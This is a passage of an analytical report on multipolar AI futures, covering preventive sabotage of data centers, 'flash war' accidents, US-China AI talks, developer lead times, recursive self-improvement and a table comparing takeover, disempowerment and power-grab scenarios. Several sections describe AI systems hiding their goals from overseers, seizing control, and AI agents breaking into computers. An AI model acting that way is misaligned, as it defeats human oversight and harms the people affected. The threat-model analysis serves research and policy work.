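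More openness about data centers would reduce these mistakes, as Hendrycks and colleagues intend. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise says that stability depends on each side being able to see enough of the other's AI work and to sabotage it. But even a good warning can come too late. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post that sketches several ways the contest could end, notes that foreign inspections came two years after a defector revealed illegal Soviet biological weapons work. In one of the post's scenarios, a state caught building superintelligence offers its rivals token concessions. They accept because they underestimate what is coming, and the state uses the extra months to finish.

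### Deciding what counts as a bid for dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to sabotage "destabilizing" projects, but the same training run can improve both a medical assistant and a cyberweapon. They also advise governments to strengthen their armies and economies with AI, which a rival could easily see as a bid for dominance. Even with a clear limit, a government would be tempted to stop just short of it and then take another small step, since no single step would seem worth a missile strike.

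The best reply is that an exact red line matters less when a government has a range of responses and can answer a small violation with a small disruption. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest working out protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", so that neither side mistakes a limited response for the start of a war. That seems sensible, but rivals would have to discuss in advance how they will attack each other, and believe what they hear. The protocols would also have to cover attacks that both sides normally deny making.

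### Computing power that survives an attack

A developer can spread its work over many sites. Suppose a project needs another three months on ten equal data centers, and an attack destroys eight of them. If the work divides perfectly, the remaining two will finish it in fifteen months, a year later than planned.

Dispersal doesn't make sabotage pointless, because a year's delay may be enough for a rival six months behind to overtake the leader. But the attacker may have to strike again, against a government that is angry and better prepared. A finished model would be harder still to eliminate, because one hidden copy would be enough to restore it. Chip production is less dispersed, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe Taiwan as central to it. But an attack there would do far more damage than an attack on one company's computers, and would also cut off the attacker's own supply of chips.

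### When sabotage leads to war

The options short of a missile strike may also disappear. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better AI surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly hard. If the leading projects also learned to withstand cyberattacks, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. In the example, the state would lose the option worth 0.35 and have to choose between waiting and war.

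Sabotage doesn't always escalate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. These cases are only moderately reassuring, because none involved two nuclear superpowers of similar strength. Germany was already at war with the saboteurs, Iran had no bomb, and North Korea was much weaker than the United States and built nuclear weapons anyway. An American or Chinese government that found hackers inside its data centers might not know whether they meant to spoil a training run or to disable its defenses before an invasion.

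*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM "compelling" but would replace its threats with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed MAIM for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) later proposed a different strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster however the race turns out, rather than to win or slow it.

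Resilience can either lower or raise the risk of war. A country that could still defend itself after losing the race would keep more than 0.05, so it would have less reason to attack. But a leader that protects its data centers well takes away its rival's option of easy sabotage. Resilience therefore seems safest when the country that is behind has it too, especially in its nuclear forces.

### War by mistake

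A preventive attack is deliberate, but a war could also start without anyone choosing it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch imagines two countries that use AI to monitor foreign arsenals, each hoping to deter the other from attacking. He calls the resulting war a "flash war" and describes two versions of it.

In the version without humans in the loop, each country sets its system to retaliate automatically if it detects an attack, annihilating the enemy and its allies. Country A's system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone.

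In the other version, teams of people watch the system's output and have public orders to retaliate if it reports an attack. Country A's system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack to one of the teams. The team follows its orders, and everyone dies, as in the first version.

Critch accepts that both wars are accidents and that more reliable detectors would make them less likely. But he also blames the practice of using huge threats to deter huge threats when countries distrust each other and have no way to calm a crisis. MAIM could add to this danger if a covert attack on a data center accidentally disrupted a military warning system that used the same computers.

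His second version somewhat understates how much people can help. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of five American missiles to be false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. Suppose each country's system has a 1% chance a year of producing a convincing false alarm. If both countries retaliate automatically, the chance of war within thirty years is about 45%. If officers reject nine false alarms in ten, it falls to about 6%. But Petrov had a reason to doubt the warning and could act on it. An officer who sees only the AI's conclusion and has two minutes to obey may be no safer than automatic retaliation.

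In the discussion of Critch's post, Carl Shulman doubted that leaders would hand over nuclear weapons so completely to AI systems too incompetent to forecast this disaster. He expected honest AI advisers to warn governments of such dangers. Another commenter replied that leaders might trust AI with military strategy because it had done well at other things. Competition could also rush them into using it before testing it properly. Shulman's argument is strong against a sudden, total handover, but weaker if generals come to depend on the systems gradually, since nobody then has to decide to trust them with everything.

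A slower war gives people more chances to make peace, but Critch doesn't think slowness guarantees survival. He also imagines a world war in which both sides reluctantly keep building robots that kill enemy citizens until nobody is left.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On September 25, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are almost identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred name.

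The White House gave no starting date for the channel, and InfoCom noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

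The July break-in at Hugging Face shows why such a channel could be useful. If those OpenAI agents had entered a Chinese power company's network instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. A quick warning from Washington that the break-in was an accident could help, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. The warning would be more convincing if it came before the victim noticed the break-in, or if it included records that the victim could check.

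Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

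The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had gone further and agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has publicly explained how it would work or be monitored. They still have to decide which operations count as major and how much a person must do.

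The understanding is aimed at the first version of Critch's flash war and does little about the second, in which people are present but rely on a faulty machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council raised a similar concern, telling VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations. Both armies also have reasons to want faster decisions. Liao said China's army had sought to use AI to act before its opponents could, and in September the American Secretary of War announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

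Human control does not rule out a preventive attack either, because people decide whether to launch one. To lower that risk, the two governments would need some assurance about what the winner of the race would do to the loser, or a way to check that neither was about to win. Sharing test methods might eventually lead to such checks. Chris McGuire, a former U.S. National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that relations allow. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

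### Whether either government expects a decisive advantage

Preventive war over AI requires leaders to believe that AI could give one side lasting control of the other. Perhaps neither government believes this, and their behavior looks more like ordinary rivalry between large economies. Washington still licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which would be strange if it expected the winner of the race to gain such control. Beijing has protested chip restrictions but hasn't publicly threatened to attack American data centers. Its first AI talks with Washington took place alongside discussions of tariffs.

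Remarks by American leaders suggest the opposite. Trump told reporters after the Shenzhen meeting that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent said that the United States must stay ahead, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. Both remarks are weak evidence. Trump's "wins" could mean military domination, but it could also mean larger profits and better weapons. Bessent's reason for staying ahead was defensive, since he said that American laboratories provide the best protection against dangerous Chinese models.

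The two governments' restraint fits a low estimate of the immediate danger about as well as it fits a belief that there is no danger. A state that takes the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously will still wait if it thinks its rival is unlikely to get one soon. It might also be sabotaging its rival already, without the public knowing.

Estimates of a rival's progress can change quickly. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a scenario in which intelligence chiefs tell a nuclear power's leaders that a rival will have superintelligence, and the means to disable their nuclear forces, within three months. The author expects tensions worse than at the peak of the Cold War, and more accidents as a result. A commenter objected that the post treats AI as a source of national power before it becomes a danger in its own right. The author replied that the most likely outcome,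 at about 58%, was an AI takeover while nations compete or fail to coordinate. Leaders who shared that view would have a reason to stop their own projects as well as their rivals', which makes a deal easier to imagine.

The newsletter Import AI concludes from Burdette and Demelash's work that if preventive attack becomes more likely when leaders believe in very powerful AI, explaining the technology to them could raise the risk of war. Keeping them uninformed is not much safer, because they might learn the truth all at once, from a report like the one in the forum post. With better information, they also have time to negotiate before either side feels desperate.

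For now, the narrow gap between the two countries in AI may be reducing the risk of a preventive attack. McGuire says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks this complicates talks on cooperation, since a country that hopes to win has less reason to accept limits. That hope also gives Beijing a reason to keep competing peacefully, which it would lose if the American lead grew until catching up looked hopeless.

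## Whether a field of comparable developers stays that way

Every multipolar scenario assumes that the leading developers or countries stay close enough in capability that none can dominate the rest. If one pulls away, the scenario becomes a single-leader one. Lead time is how many weeks or months a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. Whether a lead is dangerous depends on how much the leader can do in that time.

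### What a month's lead is worth

A follower that stays exactly one month behind the leader can still fall further behind in capability if progress speeds up. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is twice as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 20 times as capable. The gap widens because the leader gains more capability in a month, even though the follower hasn't slowed down or made a mistake.

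Real leads are often longer than a month. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The table gives the leader's advantage for leads of these sizes.

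| Lead | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 times | 2 times | 20 times |
| Four months | 2 times | 16 times | 170,000 times |
| Seven months | 3.4 times | 128 times | over a billion times |

The last column shows why the arithmetic shouldn't be taken literally, since nobody knows what it would mean for one AI to be a billion times as capable as another. "Capability" here lumps together many abilities that improve at different speeds, and a huge advantage in writing software may be little use against an army. Actual measurements don't come in doublings either. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of at least four tests of each model into one score, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A model that scores 160 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 80 in any useful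 sense.

### Hoarded ideas and leaks

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage" (2019) that even a takeoff lasting several years could produce a single winner. He thought that a 30-year lead in technology was probably not enough to conquer everyone else for much of history, but probably was during the industrial revolution, because technology was changing faster. If AI makes progress another 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years might be enough, and leads of that length are common. The leader might keep its lead by hoarding its discoveries, attracting the best staff and investors, and lobbying for rules that hold back its competitors.

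Kokotajlo withdrew an important part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). If two identical cars enter a highway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the time gap stays at three seconds. Developers would behave like this if each made all its own discoveries. In practice, much of their progress comes from ideas that anyone can use, which he compares to a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The leader then gains a little distance, but most of the time gap disappears.

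For example, if a leader has 100 private ideas in a field that publishes 100 a year, its follower is about a year behind. Once the field publishes 1,000 a year, the same 100 ideas put the leader only about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, it would need 1,000 private ideas.

On Kokotajlo's assumptions, though, the lead needed for world domination also shrinks tenfold, so the leader is about as far from domination as before. One reader asked whether the number of hoarded ideas might matter more than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that a model based on the number of ideas would probably be better. He still thought one company could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

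Another reader pointed out that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research does. A training method that takes a spy six months to steal is still valuable today, but if AI were doing years of research every month, it might be obsolete by the time it was stolen. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but was unsure whether it would help enough.

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2008 about whether one AI project could outpace all the others. Yudkowsky thought a single project could improve its own AI so quickly that it would overtake the world without outside help. Hanson replied that progress mostly comes from many small improvements made in different places, and that a project which refused to trade or share would miss most of them.

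So far the AI industry looks more like Hanson's picture. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, and by the end of March 2025 a Google reasoning model had the best score on Epoch's index. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, as Mint notes in *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. But this evidence comes from a period when people did most of the research, and people change jobs and talk to friends at other companies. An AI doing research in a company's own data center can't resign and found a competitor, although someone could still steal a copy of it.

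Hoarding also means giving up sales, as Christiano argued. According to Mint, Goldman Sachs expected Anthropic to take in $53 billion in 2026, more than ten times the year before. A company could compromise by selling most of its models and restricting the rest. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that only approved security customers have access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. Restricting a model this way makes it harder to imitate, because competitors can't use it.

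### How often the lead changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best score on Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, through June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

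Kokotajlo's correction may explain a little of this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score has grown about 90% faster since April 2024. This speedup alone would shorten a one-year lead only to a little over six months, so most of the change must have other causes. The Decoder suggests that GPT-4 was exceptionally far ahead when it came out and that competition has become much fiercer since.

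The 17 changes are between models, so they overstate how often companies overtake each other. The website Globaia, which uses the same index, counts 12 changes between laboratories since GPT-4, so some of the 17 were probably a company replacing its own model. Some may not be real changes. Epoch AI gives o1 a score of 142.7 and the Google model that followed it 144.6, but the 90% confidence intervals overlap. The index also misses any lead that a company keeps private, because it includes only models with published test results.

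Later readings show much the same pattern. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take the lead on a different index, from Artificial Analysis, PYMNTS reports. On November 26, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models the same score, 174, in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*. Commercial leads are no more secure. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was nearly three times Anthropic's, but for 2026 it expected $35 billion to Anthropic's $53 billion, according to Mint, which warns that the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently.

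This is good evidence that no developer has kept a public lead for long under present conditions, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI did most of the research.

### Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

The usual reason to expect a lead to last is that the best AI will help its owner build the next one. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that this could turn "a temporary lead" into "a durable advantage". Anthropic now delegates a growing share of its development work to AI, but says that AI can't yet design and build its own successor unaided and that reaching that point isn't inevitable.

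Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong this feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. Better AI makes research more productive, which leads to better algorithms and, in turn, better AI. They roughly calculate that the acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on Epoch's index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

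The actual figure seems to be nearer 9%. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

At 9%, the feedback adds to progress but then fades. If extra computing power lets a company train an AI system one point better than it otherwise could, its research becomes 9% more productive, which eventually makes its algorithms about 9% more efficient. In the model, that efficiency gain is worth a little over half a point. That half point brings another third of a point, and so on, until the original point has grown to about 2.3. At 14 points a year, that is two months of progress, assuming nothing leaks. At 15% or more, each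 round of gains would be at least about as large as the last, so the gains wouldn't fade.

However, an average of 9% could hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had each raised productivity by 3% and the last eight by 15%, the total gain would still have been almost fourfold, and the feedback would already have reached the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

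Several things could weaken the feedback. Even with very capable AI, researchers need computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far AI labor could replace that computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the results were inconclusive. Data could run short, or the easiest improvements could run out. AI might also improve much more at tasks with quickly checkable answers, such as making code run faster, than at other tasks. A company could then be far ahead in programming and mathematics but have little more power over the world than its rivals.

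If the feedback did become self-sustaining, the leader's advantage in months wouldn't necessarily grow, because a follower with the same feedback would accelerate too. But each month of lead would mean a larger gap in capability. The leader would also depend less on published research, which has helped followers keep up. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in power.

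### A few leaders and many followers

A field with a handful of leading firms is an oligopoly, and AI may be narrowing to even fewer. Parekh calls it a two-horse race between OpenAI and Anthropic. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, also counts two leaders, but describes OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap", so the two writers may not have the same pair in mind. (In a down round, a company sells shares at a lower valuation than before.)

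Many of the dangers require only a few developers. Two developers are enough for a race that erodes safety, and two countries for a preventive war. The chaotic races that Hobbhahn and the AI Futures Project describe require only three or four developers. Christiano's failing proxies, Critch's production web and gradual disempowerment require many organisations that use AI, but those organisations could all rent it from two or three suppliers.

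Hanson's collapse in wages needs enough competing sellers of AI labor to drive its price down, but they wouldn't all have to be at the frontier. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich, at a fraction of the cost. If customers switch to them, prices could fall even while two companies have the best models. Narayanan and Kapoor's plan for resilience likewise depends on wide access to good models, and a four-month-old model is often good enough for a defender.

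Drexler's proposal needs AI systems that differ enough to catch one another's mistakes. Two or three suppliers could provide such systems, unless they all copy the same methods. The scenario in which everyone loses influence despite mostly aligned AI is the hardest to fit into an oligopoly. Its most convincing version had about twenty leading companies, far more than exist now, in several rival blocs.

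The field could still broaden. Chatham House finds the United States and China firmly ahead, but thinks rising defense budgets and fear of depending on foreign technology could help other countries build competitive AI industries. A fall in the value of AI companies could have the same effect by shifting investment from expensive frontier models to cheaper open ones. Chatham House calls these conclusions speculative, and they concern selling and using AI more than building the most capable systems. A country could do well in that market and still have no way to restrain the leader.

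### Estimates of a single winner

Philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein have proposed a way to calculate the chance that one power-seeking AI defeats all others. In their model, the leading AI attacks its rival as soon as it can and wins permanently if the rival hasn't finished its defenses. The rival survives only if preparing the attack takes longer than the rival's lag plus the time it needs to build its defenses. For example, a rival that is 30 days behind and needs 5 days to build defenses survives only if the attack takes more than 35 days to prepare. The length of the takeoff makes no difference if it is the same for both AIs.

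In one example, the model gives at least a 92% chance of a single winner. This figure follows almost entirely from the example's assumptions that the lag lasts months while attack and defense take days. Someone who thought overcoming a nuclear-armed state would take years could put the chance far lower. The model also assumes that the leader always attacks, that the attack always works on an undefended rival, and that the leader and its rival never make a deal. In the AI Futures scenario, by contrast, the rival AIs divide up space by treaty.

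*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives one writer's personal estimates of a two-thirds chance that the leading project tries to dominate and a one-third chance that it tries to share power. The writer expects existential catastrophe to be avoided a quarter of the time if the project tries to dominate and three quarters of the time if it tries to share power. Multiplying these gives about a 17% chance of a single dominant nation and a 25% chance of a multipolar outcome, which leaves the 58% chance of catastrophe mentioned earlier.

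The author gives no data for these inputs, and the ranking is sensitive to them. If attempts at domination avoided catastrophe half the time, the chance of a single dominant nation would be 33%, higher than that of a multipolar outcome. The categories also differ from the usual ones. "Multipolar" includes worlds where the nuclear powers build one superintelligence together, or where a country gains a decisive advantage and then gives it up, so the 25% is not an estimate of how likely developers are to stay level. "Catastrophe" includes worlds where a single AI has taken over, so the 17% leaves those out.

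## How the dangers differ between scenarios, and why

The chance of a single winner matters for safety only if having one leading developer creates different dangers from having several. The table compares the multipolar scenarios with the two single-leader dangers. The remedies follow from each scenario's reasoning, though the original sources don't always propose them.

| Scenario | Main actors | Takeoff | Does alignment work? | What drives the harm | End state | Remedy |
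|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation economy (Hanson) | Many firms and copied workers | Fast once emulation exists | Ems have human minds | Copying pushes wages down to hardware cost | Owners grow rich, others need support | Wide ownership of capital |
| AI services (Drexler) | Many services, any number of owners | Fast, through automated research | Mostly, one task at a time | Misuse, or services that merge into an agent | People stay in charge if they prepare | Bounded tasks, independent critics |
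| Failing proxies and influence-seekers (Christiano) | Many organisations that use AI | Fairly slow | No | Training rewards what people can measure | People lose control, perhaps in a crisis | Better alignment, capacity to recover |
| Production web (Critch) | Many companies | Slow in most versions | Partly | Competition to produce | Extinction | Rules and deals that ease competition |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit) | Companies, states and cultures | Slow | It may | Falling need for people | People lose influence, perhaps their livelihoods | Protection of human influence in all three areas |
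| Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Many developers and users | Slow spread | Unsolved, but outside controls hold | Careless or malicious use | Social harm, with people in charge | Resilience, liability, wide access |
| Near-level developers (Hobbhahn, AI Futures Project) | Three or four companies | Fast | Partly, or for one AI among several | Haste, with several dangers at once | Anything from war to a treaty between AIs | Coordination, computing power for the aligned AI |
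| Preventive attack | Two nuclear powers | Fast, or leaders expect it to be | It may | Fear of a rival's decisive advantage | War | Credible assurances, inspection |
| AI takeover | One leading AI | Fast | No | Goals acquired in training | Extinction | Slower development, readable reasoning |
| Power grab | A few people who control AI | Fast for exclusive access, any speed otherwise | Yes | Ambition | Lasting tyranny | Audits for secret loyalties, several suppliers |

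Solving alignment would prevent the AI takeover and much of what Christiano describes. It would do far less about falling wages, a government that no longer needs its citizens, or a preventive attack, and it could make a power grab easier. *Against racing to AGI* therefore argues that a country wouldn't be safe even if it won the race with an AI it controls, because it would still face misuse, slow damage to society and a gradual takeover by aligned AI. A danger that has been blocked can also return, because safeguards that stop misuse today may fail after the technology or the people in charge change.

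Competition also drives harm in single-leader stories such as *AI 2027*, where the main argument against stopping is that a rival is close behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought falling behind a rival was unacceptable. A race among several developers can therefore lead to a takeover by one AI.

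### How much the number of developers explains

In half of the multipolar scenarios, change is mostly slow and AI is in use everywhere, while the takeover in *AI 2027* is fast and begins inside one company. Comparing those scenarios with *AI 2027* doesn't show which difference matters. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, sort such stories by whether AI ability jumps suddenly, whether one system takes over or many, and what goals the systems pursue. Comparing scenarios that share some of these assumptions gives a rough idea of what each assumption contributes.

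Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast and gradual disempowerment both involve many developers, slow change and wide use of AI, yet people stay in control in the forecast and may lose everything in gradual disempowerment. The number of developers can't explain these different outcomes, because it is about the same in both. The two scenarios differ on whether AI will leave people any useful work and whether courts and regulators can keep up.

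Critch's production web has a slow version and a fast one, with similar companies and the same ending. This is weak evidence that speed matters less than competition, because Critch wrote the versions to show that such details don't change the result. A slow version also gives governments more chances to step in.

Christiano's influence-seekers and the AI in *AI 2027* both hide their goals from people who can't check them, and people lose control in both stories. With many systems, people lose control in a crisis rather than through one AI's plan, and some countries might hold out. The AI Futures Project's two scenarios come closest to changing only the number of leading developers, since both have a fast takeoff, but they differ in too many other ways to show whether that number explains the different dangers.

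The number of developers matters most where the danger comes directly from a race or a lead. A developer can seize power through exclusive access only if it is ahead of the others, and a preventive attack requires a rival. In most race models, risk rises with the number of competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above a critical level. Once AI is in wide use, though, whether people keep control seems to depend less on the number of developers than on how easily AI can replace people and who can still correct it.

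### The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) deliberately varied some of these assumptions in *Advanced AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They placed five scenarios on a chart with the speed of AI progress on one axis and the concentration of development on the other, and gave each scenario two endings.

In "Plateau", progress slows in 2026 and AI spreads through small, cheap models that run on phones and laptops. A leading company then gambles on an enormous training run. In the happier ending, the run disappoints, investors leave, and people have time to get used to AI as an ordinary tool. In the other ending, it succeeds, and four months later a second company releases a comparable model that anyone can download. By December 2027, a research group has removed the protections against retraining that model for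 harm. Criminals use the altered model to attack shops, transport networks and local governments, and nobody can recall the files. Governments ban the publication of large models, and smaller businesses pay the closed-model companies to defend them.

Development is spread out when the two endings diverge, so how concentrated it is can't explain why one is pleasant and the other chaotic. In the chaotic ending, the AI is more capable and few organisations heed the warnings to prepare.

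In "Big AI", a handful of American companies dominate. Its endings are an economy that grows but leaves workers behind, and companies too powerful for governments to challenge. But "Big AI" also assumes capable agents and plentiful investment, while AI in "Plateau" runs short of data and money. Even writers who set out to vary how much a few companies dominate changed other things too. That may be hard to avoid, because expensive models favor a few rich companies, and when progress stalls, those behind can catch up.

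"Plateau" already looks wrong about timing. In that scenario, progress flattens and funding dries up during 2026, but the best score on Epoch's index has kept rising. RAND also varied centralisation in a set of eight scenarios, according to geopolitic.ro (2025). Decentralised development strengthens China in one scenario and centralised development strengthens the United States in another, so the comparison is more about who gains power than how catastrophe happens.

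### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity can't recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes between decisive and accumulative forms of it. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that causes either outcome. An accumulative catastrophe comes from smaller disruptions that weaken society over time, until a shock causes a permanent collapse.

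In Kasirzadeh's account, a decisive catastrophe starts with one superintelligence that reaches into every part of society and grows unchecked, while an accumulative catastrophe starts with many AI systems that each affect only some parts of society but whose effects reinforce one another. In her example of an accumulative catastrophe, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, people can't tell real news from fake, and household devices give hackers many ways in. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In a healthier society, the same attack might have been an ordinary disaster.

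Kasirzadeh associates decisive risk with one AI and accumulative risk with many, but neither depends on the number of developers. Her 2040 scenario has a handful of dominant companies and two rival economic blocs. A preventive nuclear attack would be decisive, but it requires two powers. Accumulative risk could come from a single company if it supplied all the systems that slowly replace a country's workers, officials and soldiers. Christiano's story combines both types, with years of hidden weakening before a sudden break.

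Kasirzadeh discusses the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, so that COVID-19, for example, began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim that damage would spread, but most economies recovered from it. For a collapse to be permanent, something like the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's story would also have to stop people from rebuilding.

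*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) explains how separate harms could weaken a society's ability to deal with any of them. Responding to cyberattacks uses up money and officials' time. Inequality can turn people against the state, while the rich can buy protection and so have less reason to act. False information makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. Suppose a country suffers nine serious cyberattacks a month and can repair the damage from ten. If unrest lowers that capacity to eight, the country falls one attack further behind every month, even though attacks haven't increased.

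Bales starts with a multipolar world in which people can keep up with the pace of change and no AI has unlimited ambitions. He doesn't argue for these assumptions and deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong. He describes how this world could lead to extreme concentration of power, a general loss of control, or an AI takeover. An AI could take over with less ability if society had already handed it most decisions and could no longer organise a response. If he is right, slow damage makes a sudden catastrophe more likely, and a world that starts out multipolar may not stay that way.

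The distinction also affects oversight. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced projects to guard against decisive risks, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share their findings. A regulator that examined each AI product separately could approve them all and still miss their combined effect.

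### Which scenarios researchers found most likely

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. The results came out in 2021. Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. Their answers therefore rank the dangers but don't estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

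The options were a single hostile AI that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, each of the two parts of Christiano's story, a war that AI makes worse, deliberate misuse, and "other scenarios". The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. (Medians, unlike averages, needn't add up to 100%.)

Respondents disagreed a lot despite these similar medians. The middle half of the answers for the single hostile AI ran from 5% to 20%. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Respondents also reported low confidence in their answers, with a median self-rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

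About 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single hostile AI scenario since entering the field. They may have learned of other scenarios rather than come to find this one less plausible in itself. The survey doesn't support the view that researchers worried mainly about one AI taking over. But it can't isolate the effect of the number of developers, because war and misuse could happen with one leading developer or several. The definition of catastrophe also included disasters that better use of AI would have prevented, and the organisers accepted that respondents might not have read it that way.

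The survey predates ChatGPT, the production web and the paper on gradual disempowerment, so it records what a small field thought before most of today's evidence existed. No later survey seems to have asked researchers to divide the probability the same way.

### Concentrating AI or spreading it

Some of the remedies in the table conflict. Having fewer projects may reduce racing but makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Having more projects has the opposite effects, and also gives more people access to dangerous tools.

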